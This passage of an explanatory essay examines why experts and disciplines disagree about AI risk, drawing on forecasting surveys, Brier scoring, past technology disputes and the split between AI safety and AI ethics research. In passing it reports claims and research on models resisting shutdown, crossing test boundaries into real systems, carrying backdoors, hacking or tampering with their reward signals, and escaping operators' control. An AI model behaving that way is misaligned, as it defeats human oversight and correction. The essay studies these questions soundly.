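# Why disciplines disagree about AI risk, and how earlier expert disputes over dangerous technology were settled

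## What do experts disagree about, and how could one group be shown to be right?

AI risk means the harms that artificial intelligence causes now or might cause later. The people who study it work in technical fields (computer science, engineering and the natural sciences), in humanistic and social fields (philosophy, history, law, theology, sociology and the study of science and technology) and in economics. They disagree about how large the danger is, in some cases by a factor of more than a hundred. Experts split in similar ways over nuclear power and genetic engineering decades ago, and later evidence has favoured one side in some of those disputes. The dispute over AI is younger, and much of it concerns events that have not happened. Whether either side could be shown to be right depends on which danger and what kind of claim they are arguing about.

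### The dangers grouped under "AI risk"

Some harms from AI are already clear. Criminals use it to write scams, imitate voices for fraud and make intimate images of people without their consent. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a faked video spread the false news that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for governments by more than 100 independent experts, found that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are scarce. The closest thing to a count is a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than that in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Software gathers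 these records from news stories, so the total rises with press attention as well as with harm.

The evidence is only partial for large accidents and large-scale misuse, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, a pathogen built with a chatbot's help, or the failure of one AI supplier that many banks depend on. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. For biological weapons, the evidence comes mostly from tests of what models know. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains hard to assess how far the difficulty of obtaining materials would still stop such a person.

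Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The evidence for it is the thinnest, and consists of theory, modelling and laboratory tests. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though their relevant abilities were improving. By November the World Internet Conference could cite cases in which models had crossed the intended boundaries of a test and affected real systems. Like many writers, the conference also puts "catastrophic and existential" risks in a single category, which hides an important difference for forecasting. Forecasters can use past events to estimate how often catastrophes that kill a million people happen, but they have no past human extinction to use.

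One expert may think fraud is urgent and extinction is far-fetched, while another worries about extinction and sees fraud as a matter for the police. They can appear to hold opposite views of "AI risk" without contradicting each other on any point.

### Five kinds of disagreement

When experts do contradict each other, they can disagree about different kinds of claims. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) broke arguments about AI into premises, the statements that support a conclusion, and sorted the premises into five types. These types can also be used to classify disagreements.

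| Kind | An AI example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts | One biologist thinks today's chatbots give a novice real help in making a dangerous virus, and another thinks they add nothing to a web search. | Tests and data that researchers can collect now |
| Forecasts | One researcher expects AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2035, and another doubts it will do so this century. | Waiting, if the forecast has a date and a clear outcome |
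| Causes | One engineer holds that a capable enough system will tend to resist shutdown, and another that it will have only the drives its designers give it. | Experiments and comparison of cases |
| Definitions | Two psychologists agree that a companion chatbot makes its users less lonely but differ on whether this counts as friendship. | Agreement on wording; no measurement will do it |
| Values | Two economists expect the same job losses but differ on whether cheaper goods for everyone justify them. | Bargaining, persuasion or a vote |

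Evidence can settle the first three kinds of disagreement, at least in principle, but it cannot by itself settle the last two. Most real disputes mix them. Koçak and colleagues compared statements about employment by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will concentrate in few hands and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about two value judgements, one of which is whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts. New data could settle the two causal questions but not the value judgements.

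To measure how common each kind of disagreement is, the researchers used a group of language models to extract guests' arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and find where optimists and pessimists first disagree. On existential risk, 40% of these splits concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Present facts made up about 39% of the premises, so the two sides relied on them much more often than they disagreed about them. On jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the splits. Values and definitions made up a larger share of the splits than of the premises only in the debate over AI companions, and that sample was too small to rule out chance.

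These percentages are tentative because one host chose the guests, most of the pairs never argued with each other, and speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. People's public reasons may also differ from their private ones. Still, the finding sets AI apart from some earlier controversies. *Patterns of Conflict About Risky Technologies* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1984) collected 162 technology disputes and placed them on a scale from purely factual to purely value-laden. Disputes about drugs and consumer products were mainly factual, while those about nuclear power and genetic engineering depended heavily on values. If the argument over existential risk from AI does rest on causes and forecasts, evidence could decide it, and forecasters have a well-tested way of scoring predictions.

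### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Early tests of calibration used weather forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Forecasts giving an 80% or higher chance of rain were badly overconfident, since it rained in only half of those cases.

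A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of the same problem with rare events, where a forecaster who always gives the usual rate can look better calibrated than one who tries to pick out the exceptions.

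The score that Brier proposed in the same article rewards both qualities. In its usual modern form it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

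Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the other three adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A second forecaster gives 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the three that did not. Each forecast is off by 0.1, so the score is 0.1² = 0.01. The second forecaster's measured calibration is slightly worse, since the events at 90% all happened, but the forecasts are far more informative.

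Brier wanted a rule that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. Suppose they believe the chance is p and announce q. The penalty they should expect is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and announces 100% to sound decisive should expect a penalty of 0.30 in place of 0.21. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately and so ran from 0 to 2. The ten forecasts he used as an illustration scored 0.19 on that scale, where an unvarying 30% would have scored 0.42.)

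### Why forecasts of extinction resist scoring

All of this depends on repetition. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, and after a few hundred days luck averages out. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, and a forecast about whether one will happen by 2100 can't be checked until then.

Even reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried specialists put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. A sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments), put it at 0.12%. The worried group therefore gave a safe outcome a probability of 0.80, and the sceptics gave it 0.9988. If that outcome occurred, it would favour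 the sceptics by 0.9988 / 0.80, or about 1.25 to 1. An observer who had thought both groups equally likely to be right would then give the sceptics about a 56% chance of being right. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about fourteen separate dangers of this kind, each with the same split in the forecasts and each passing without incident.

The Brier score does not help settle the dispute. After a century without a catastrophe, the sceptics would score better, with almost exactly zero against the worried group's 0.04. But even if the true chance had been 20%, as the worried group forecast, the sceptics would score better four times in five. A catastrophe would favour the worried group's forecast by about 167 to 1, though there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

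Neither group can rely on its record in other areas to show that it is right about AI risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of predictions about human-level AI, points out that forecasters who do well on questions about next year's test scores may do badly on vague questions about the distant future. No data exist to show whether to give more weight to the judgement of AI researchers, who know the subject, or of superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

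Some critics think probability estimates of AI risk do more harm than good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures are speculation presented as numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the more technical objection that ignorance dominates AI risk and a single probability is the wrong way to express ignorance. If one face of a die certainly bears a star and three more might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a careful answer gives both limits. This is a fair point, but a range is harder to prove wrong than a single number, and a wide enough range can never be wrong. Single estimates such as 20% and 0.12% at least make it possible to calculate how little a century without catastrophe would help show which is right.

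The remaining evidence is indirect, and near-term forecasts are one source of it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that matter most take decades to resolve and the ones that resolve quickly may have little to do with them. The paper suggests using clusters of early indicators, each with its own link to the long-run danger. It also suggests "reciprocal scoring", in which separate teams of proven forecasters predict each other's median answer and learn within days how close they came. This tests directly how well they predict other forecasters, but only indirectly how well they predict the world. So far, near-term accuracy has been a poor guide to the larger question. After 38 questions from a 2022 tournament had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters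 get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how much existential risk they expected.

Past disputes allow a better test, because in some of them researchers later measured the thing in question, such as the rate of accidents or the effect of a dose. Those measurements count for more than any other evidence. Where there are none, one can still ask whether the rules or truce that ended the argument lasted as new evidence and new people arrived. This is the weakest of the three tests, because a settlement may last either on a sound technical basis or because it was easy to keep and nobody had a reason to reopen it.

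### Trans-scientific questions and forums

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called a question trans-scientific if people can state it in the language of science but science cannot answer it. His best-known example concerns small doses of radiation. Extrapolation from high doses implied that 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half of one per cent. Checking this directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at around one in ten million per reactor per year. The only direct check would be to run something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

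Both of those questions have answers, but finding them would be too expensive. Weinberg also counted as trans-science cases in which the subject varies too much for prediction, such as how a particular statesman will behave in a crisis, and cases that turn on what is valuable and so have no factual answer. A letter to the journal that had published him, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. His own example supports the objection. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) describes how a US National Academy of Sciences committee returned to low-dose radiation in 2005. The experiment with 8 billion mice had not been done, but other evidence had accumulated, and the committee found a stronger case than before for the view that cancer risk is proportional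 to dose, with no safe threshold.

The probability that AI causes human extinction is like the reactor question, but harder to settle because nobody can observe many civilisations and count how many survive. Researchers can already test some of the causal claims behind it, such as the claim that models resist shutdown.

Weinberg thought the type of question determined who should handle it. His example was the supersonic airliner, then in dispute in the United States. Whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer was a scientific question, which specialists should settle by criticising each other's work. Whether the engines' exhaust would thin the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, and he thought a formal hearing, with opposing witnesses before a board that had the power to decide, might help clarify it. Whether to build the aircraft at all was a political question. He thought one particular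 merit of hearings was that they push scientists to admit where their knowledge stops, which neither side in the radiation dispute had been willing to do.

A forum here means any organised setting in which experts assess a danger together. Scientific conferences, review committees and forecasting panels qualify, as do licensing hearings and citizen boards, where lay members question the experts and may have the final say. A series of separate essays or interviews is not a forum, because the contributors don't have to answer each other.

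Forums can end an argument about a danger without assessing the danger, as happened with reactor emissions. By Weinberg's account, engineers learned to build reactors that released a hundredth or less of what the original rules allowed, and regulators began to lower the limits to match. The argument over the old limit subsided, although nobody had found out how emissions at that level would have affected people living nearby.

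## How far apart are the disciplines when their views of AI are measured?

The most direct way to find out whether disciplines disagree about AI is to ask people from several of them the same questions and compare the answers. The comparison measures both between-group variation, the distance between the typical views of two groups, and within-group variation, how much the members of one group differ among themselves. A person's field would be a good guide to their forecast if, for example, most computer scientists expected fast progress and most economists slow progress, but a poor one if forecasts in both fields covered the same wide range. Two recent surveys made this comparison, and both found that field was a poor guide.

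### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is the larger of the two. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to question the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, called waves. By then 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, many of them at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

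The organisers looked for people a government would be likely to consult, such as authors of highly cited papers, economists who study new technology and engineers who had worked on leading models. They sorted these people by current employer, so the four groups reflect workplace as well as training. A computer scientist who had moved to an AI company, for example, counted as industry. Experts earn about $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy, and the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

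For many questions the panellists give a range as well as a best guess, so the variation in their forecasts can be split into each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of American work hours in 2030 and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average of their individual variances is 5² = 25. Their estimates each lie 5 points from the mean of 15, so the variance between them is also 25. The total is 50, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues did this calculation for the whole panel, 51% of the variation came from disagreement between individuals and 49% from each individual's own uncertainty.

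The 51% measures how much experts disagree with one another, whatever their field. To see whether field explained any of this disagreement, the researchers compared the four groups in pairs. Six pairs and 68 forecasts gave 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%), while chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues concluded that there was no systematic difference between the groups, and noted that this conflicts with the popular picture of sceptical economists and excitable AI companies.

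With about 70 people in a group, a test of this kind will usually detect a gap of half a standard deviation but often miss a smaller one, so the result is better evidence against large gaps between fields than against small ones. The 12 or so extra significant results are also hard to interpret because the same people answered all the questions, so the tests are not independent.

The differences between individual experts are much easier to see than those between the groups. A quarter of the experts expected generative AI to assist at most 9% of American work hours in 2030, and another quarter expected at least 30%. A quarter gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter gave it less than 30%. Experts from any of the four groups could have been in the high or low quarter.

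Experts and the public were further apart. The median member of the public expected AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from the experts on 69% of the forecasts, and where they differed they usually expected less progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected self-driving taxis to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median expert expected 20%.

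The panel's views have since shifted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for a second time. The scale compares technologies, with 8 standing for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first rating. Of the rest, those who raised their rating made up 15% of participants and those who lowered it made up 11%.

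### Forecasts of catastrophe

The first three waves covered AI progress, its use in science and its spread through society. Agreement between fields on those subjects does not show that they agree about danger. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt more directly with danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the main results.

Panellists estimated the chance of an event before the end of 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The panellists also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. They did this separately for a world in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains an assistant to human workers, and one in which it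 progresses so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people can accept the right-hand column and still reach different estimates of the danger because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. If we leave out moderate progress, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance has an overall estimate for 2100 of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Someone who gives it a 50% chance has an estimate of 6%, about twice as high.

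A twofold gap is far smaller than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, where the worried and sceptical camps' estimates differed more than a hundredfold. The organisers brought the two camps together because their views were opposed, so the exercise shows how far apart informed people can be but doesn't measure the gap between whole professions.

The summary of the ninth wave gives a single median for all the experts, so it does not show whether computer scientists, economists and policy researchers differ on catastrophe. The earlier waves hint at where a difference might come from. If the groups expect similar progress, a large difference in their fears would have to come from what they think rapid progress would lead to. Economists and AI specialists do disagree about what it would do to the economy.

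### Economists and AI experts on the economy

The second survey separated the speed of AI progress from its economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) analysed forecasts from 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from AI policy). Superforecasters and members of the public also took part. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the American economy first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, then assuming that progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid.

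Economists and AI experts gave nearly the same answers about the speed of AI progress. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a 7% to 20% chance, and the middle half of the AI experts gave it 5% to 20%. Their forecasts of economic growth, made without assuming a scenario, were also close. Every group's median for the five years to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year, slightly above most official forecasts. For the years before 2050, economists expected 2.5% and AI experts 3.0%.

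The gap opened when they all had to assume rapid progress and look ahead to 2050.

| Median forecast for the US in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Annual growth in output per hour worked | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Labour's share of national income | 45% | 40% |
| Unemployment rate | 6% | 8% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $100,000 | $95,000 |
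| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 80% | 80% |

Both groups expect labour's share to fall from about 55% in 2025, with workers losing ground to owners of capital. The AI experts expect faster economic growth but less benefit to the typical household. An economy growing at 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, compared with 20 years at 3.5%.

Even these gaps are small beside the uncertainty on each side. The median economist's range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7% (the 10th and 90th percentiles), and the AI experts' central forecast falls well within it. Karger and colleagues concluded that differences between groups were small relative to disagreement within them. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers to match the wider list of people they had invited, but they had too few AI experts to do the same, so the right-hand column of the table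 reflects the answers of 52 volunteers and may not represent the profession.

Karger and colleagues also examined what the economists disagreed about. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variation in forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what would happen to the economy under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. The researchers contrasted this with Tom Cunningham's 2025 review of the debate, which concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about AI and hardly at all about economics.

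The method Karger and colleagues used may overstate the contrast. For example, if two economists both assume "rapid progress" but only one pictures capable robots, the calculation would count their disagreement about technology as a disagreement about economics. The researchers acknowledged this, but judged from the written explanations that most participants had pictured something similar.

Two groups can make similar forecasts and still disagree about policy. Economists expected 61% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030 and the public expected 62%, yet 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with only 14% of economists. A survey that collects only forecasts will miss such differences, which could also exist between academic fields.

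### A probability and a worry

In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. The survey was for AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the long-run future of AI. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half the respondents gave 5% or more. Campaigners and journalists have since quoted the figure as evidence that AI researchers fear their own work.

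In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers and kept 4,260 responses for analysis (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 replies and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three categories per reply.

About 3% of the replies mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a separate survey of the British public.

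The 3% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, though some of those replies describe worries close to existential risk. Adding all three to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, and less if some replies fell under two headings. Even then, about nine in ten researchers put another worry first.

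Both results can be true. A researcher may believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending human civilisation at some point and that criminals will certainly use it for fraud this year. That researcher would answer 5% when asked for a probability, but may well name fraud when asked for a single worry. Asking for a single worry also misses everyone who ranks extinction second, so it understates how many researchers take the danger seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

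Still, the two answers are hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, so anyone who ranked worries by multiplying probability by harm would put extinction first. Most people don't rank their worries that way, and some may also discount a probability they consider little more than a guess. Many respondents may also never have thought about the number before taking the survey, and may have written 5% to mean "unlikely". The effects of wording described below give that explanation some support.

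The two teams' backgrounds help to explain why they asked different questions. O'Donovan's team works in a department of science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies decide what counts as a risk and whose opinion matters. The team expected those closest to a technology to be less certain about it than outsiders, and wanted to record the variety of their concerns. It objected that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a single probability hides uncertainty and leaves no room to define the danger differently. AI Impacts asked for forecasts because it wanted to predict how AI would develop. Its team included a psychologist and a computer scientist, so the divide is not simply between two disciplines. But disciplinary differences show more clearly in the teams' choice of questions than anywhere in the LEAP results.

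AI researchers' worries also varied with their beliefs about the technology. Among those who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Researchers who did not think it inevitable were far more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%).

### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues found that wording strongly affected the answers in their own survey. When they asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, it gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. They also asked a different set of respondents for the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that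 this would lead to extinction or a similar outcome. The median was 10%, double the answer to the broader question, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction.

The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others filled in the blank in "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike as a guide, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Few people have an intuitive feel for numbers that small, and people tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for extinction, and 5% in particular.

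Different definitions of catastrophe produce different estimates, which can look like disagreement. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's, with 272 participants. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the participants thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years.

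The Delphi study's far more alarming result isn't directly comparable with the ninth wave of LEAP, whose median expert gave at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, because the two defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi study counted any one of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. LEAP's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many deaths. A single very costly cyberattack could meet the Delphi study's financial test without killing anybody.

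In LEAP's first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best description of events. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different claims, because a panellist could answer 23% either from certainty that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or from a belief that there was a 23% chance everyone would. After a critic writing as titotal explained the error, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in its paper and public summary.

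Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could handle half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and that panellists could not choose less progress. One of the organisers replied that panellists were told to pick the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived. By late 2026 models often completed software jobs of that length, which supports the organisers on that point. Neither objection affects the comparison between fields, because all four groups read the same descriptions and most of the 408 comparisons came from other questions.

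### Who answered, and who is missing

Most people invited to these surveys did not take part. LEAP's organisers listed about 4,000 people in the four groups, and 280 of them, or 7%, completed a survey. The completion rate was highest among policy researchers, at 11%, and lowest among people on the industry list, at 3.5%. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or 3%, finished. O'Donovan and colleagues reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey; 5.3% completed it. Grace and colleagues had a higher rate, about 15%.

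A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, which sometimes seems to happen. Murphy and colleagues point to a survey from the early 2010s in which researchers in theoretical AI were more likely to reply and more likely to worry about AI. In their own panel, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The organisers gave the first group less weight and the second more, which hardly changed the overall results.

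That is only partly reassuring, because weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers recorded, such as age, employer and ties to a movement, and nobody measured how interesting each person finds questions about AI. The samples of economists have a similar problem. LEAP and Karger and colleagues recruited many of them from researchers who study AI, growth or new technology, and only two of the 69 economists in the second survey came from its list of famous economists. Economists who consider AI unimportant may have written nothing about it, which would make them hard for the organisers to find.

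The largest gap in the data is in the humanistic and social fields. Neither LEAP nor Karger and colleagues had a separate group for philosophers, historians, lawyers, theologians or sociologists. Some are probably among LEAP's policy researchers, whose employers include the Institute for Law & AI and the Data & Society Research Institute, but the published results do not list them separately. O'Donovan and colleagues and Grace and colleagues recruited through AI papers, which brought in few people from outside technical fields. The finding that field makes little difference therefore covers only computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. Whether philosophers and engineers would give different numbers for the same question has not been measured, although public arguments about AI often set them against each other.

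## What divides AI safety researchers, AI ethics researchers and sceptics?

A person's field is a poor guide to their forecast about AI, but public arguments tend to be between the same few groups. AI safety researchers mainly try to anticipate harm from more capable systems, such as an AI that escapes its operators' control. AI ethics researchers mainly study injustice and harm from systems in use, such as hiring software that favours men. Sceptics doubt that AI will become as powerful or as dangerous as safety researchers expect.

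None of these three groups is a discipline. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety community to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies. Both communities therefore have roots in the humanities and social sciences, and both now publish much of their work at computer science conferences.

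### Who writes papers with whom

To measure how far the two communities have separated, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They chose 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" (when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), and 102 for ethics. They kept papers with at least one keyword, then used a language model to remove those that were not really about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

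Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. They classed papers with only safety keywords (a score of 1) as safety, papers with only ethics keywords (a score of 0) as ethics, and the rest as mixed. Fewer than one paper in ten was mixed. They scored authors the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

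In this co-authorship network, 83.1% of links stayed inside one community. The published percentages imply that safety authors account for about 55% of the ends of these links and ethics authors for about 45%. If people chose co-authors without regard to community, about half the links (0.55² + 0.45²) would stay inside one, so the two communities collaborate with each other less than chance would predict.

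However, the 83.1% figure does not show how many regular authors have used the vocabulary of both communities. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay inside their own community. These two figures produce exactly 83.1% overall if the calculation excludes mixed authors or assigns each of them to one side.

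Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety author to an ethics author. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 53%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people write with many others. The test of distance is stronger evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

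A co-authorship network cannot show what researchers believe. People write with colleagues who share their department or funding, and two researchers who have never met may agree about the chance of extinction. An engineer who protects image-recognition software against attack may count as a safety author without expecting any catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, not a lack of intellectual exchange. They also excluded preprints, where much safety work first appears.

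### How the two communities treat each other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Topics found only in the ethics papers included facial recognition, racial disparity and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision, while those found only in the safety papers included catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models and agents that tamper with their own reward signals. Ethics researchers mostly studied injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

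Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the tension between the communities, each with advantages and drawbacks.

| Way of handling the tension | What it involves | Advantage | Drawback | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | Exposes assumptions about whose evidence counts | Can turn into personal attacks | 32 |
| Disengagement | Declining to discuss the other side's concerns | Keeps attention on concrete work | Leaves caricatures uncorrected | 3,373 |
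| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sharing conferences and panels without debating differences | Helps build broad coalitions | Neglects problems that fall between the two | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Mapping disagreements and working together where possible | Produces joint tests, standards and proposals | May dilute positions that ought to stay distinct | 59 |

A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. Papers that scored high on both were classed as bridging, those high only on engagement as confrontation, those high only on combining ideas as coexistence, and those low on both as disengagement.

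Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but few of these are likely to be deliberate refusals. A study of bias in loan decisions need not discuss superintelligence, yet the scale puts it in the same category as a deliberate refusal to engage. The smaller counts are also uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

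Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side. Some argued that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack, and others that talk of future extinction obscures present harm. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, but usually in passing. The two communities engage with each other most directly on whose values an AI system should follow. About 30% of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with protecting models against attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do.

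Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not ask the communities to merge or to adopt a common philosophy. They suggest joint work on problems that already concern both:

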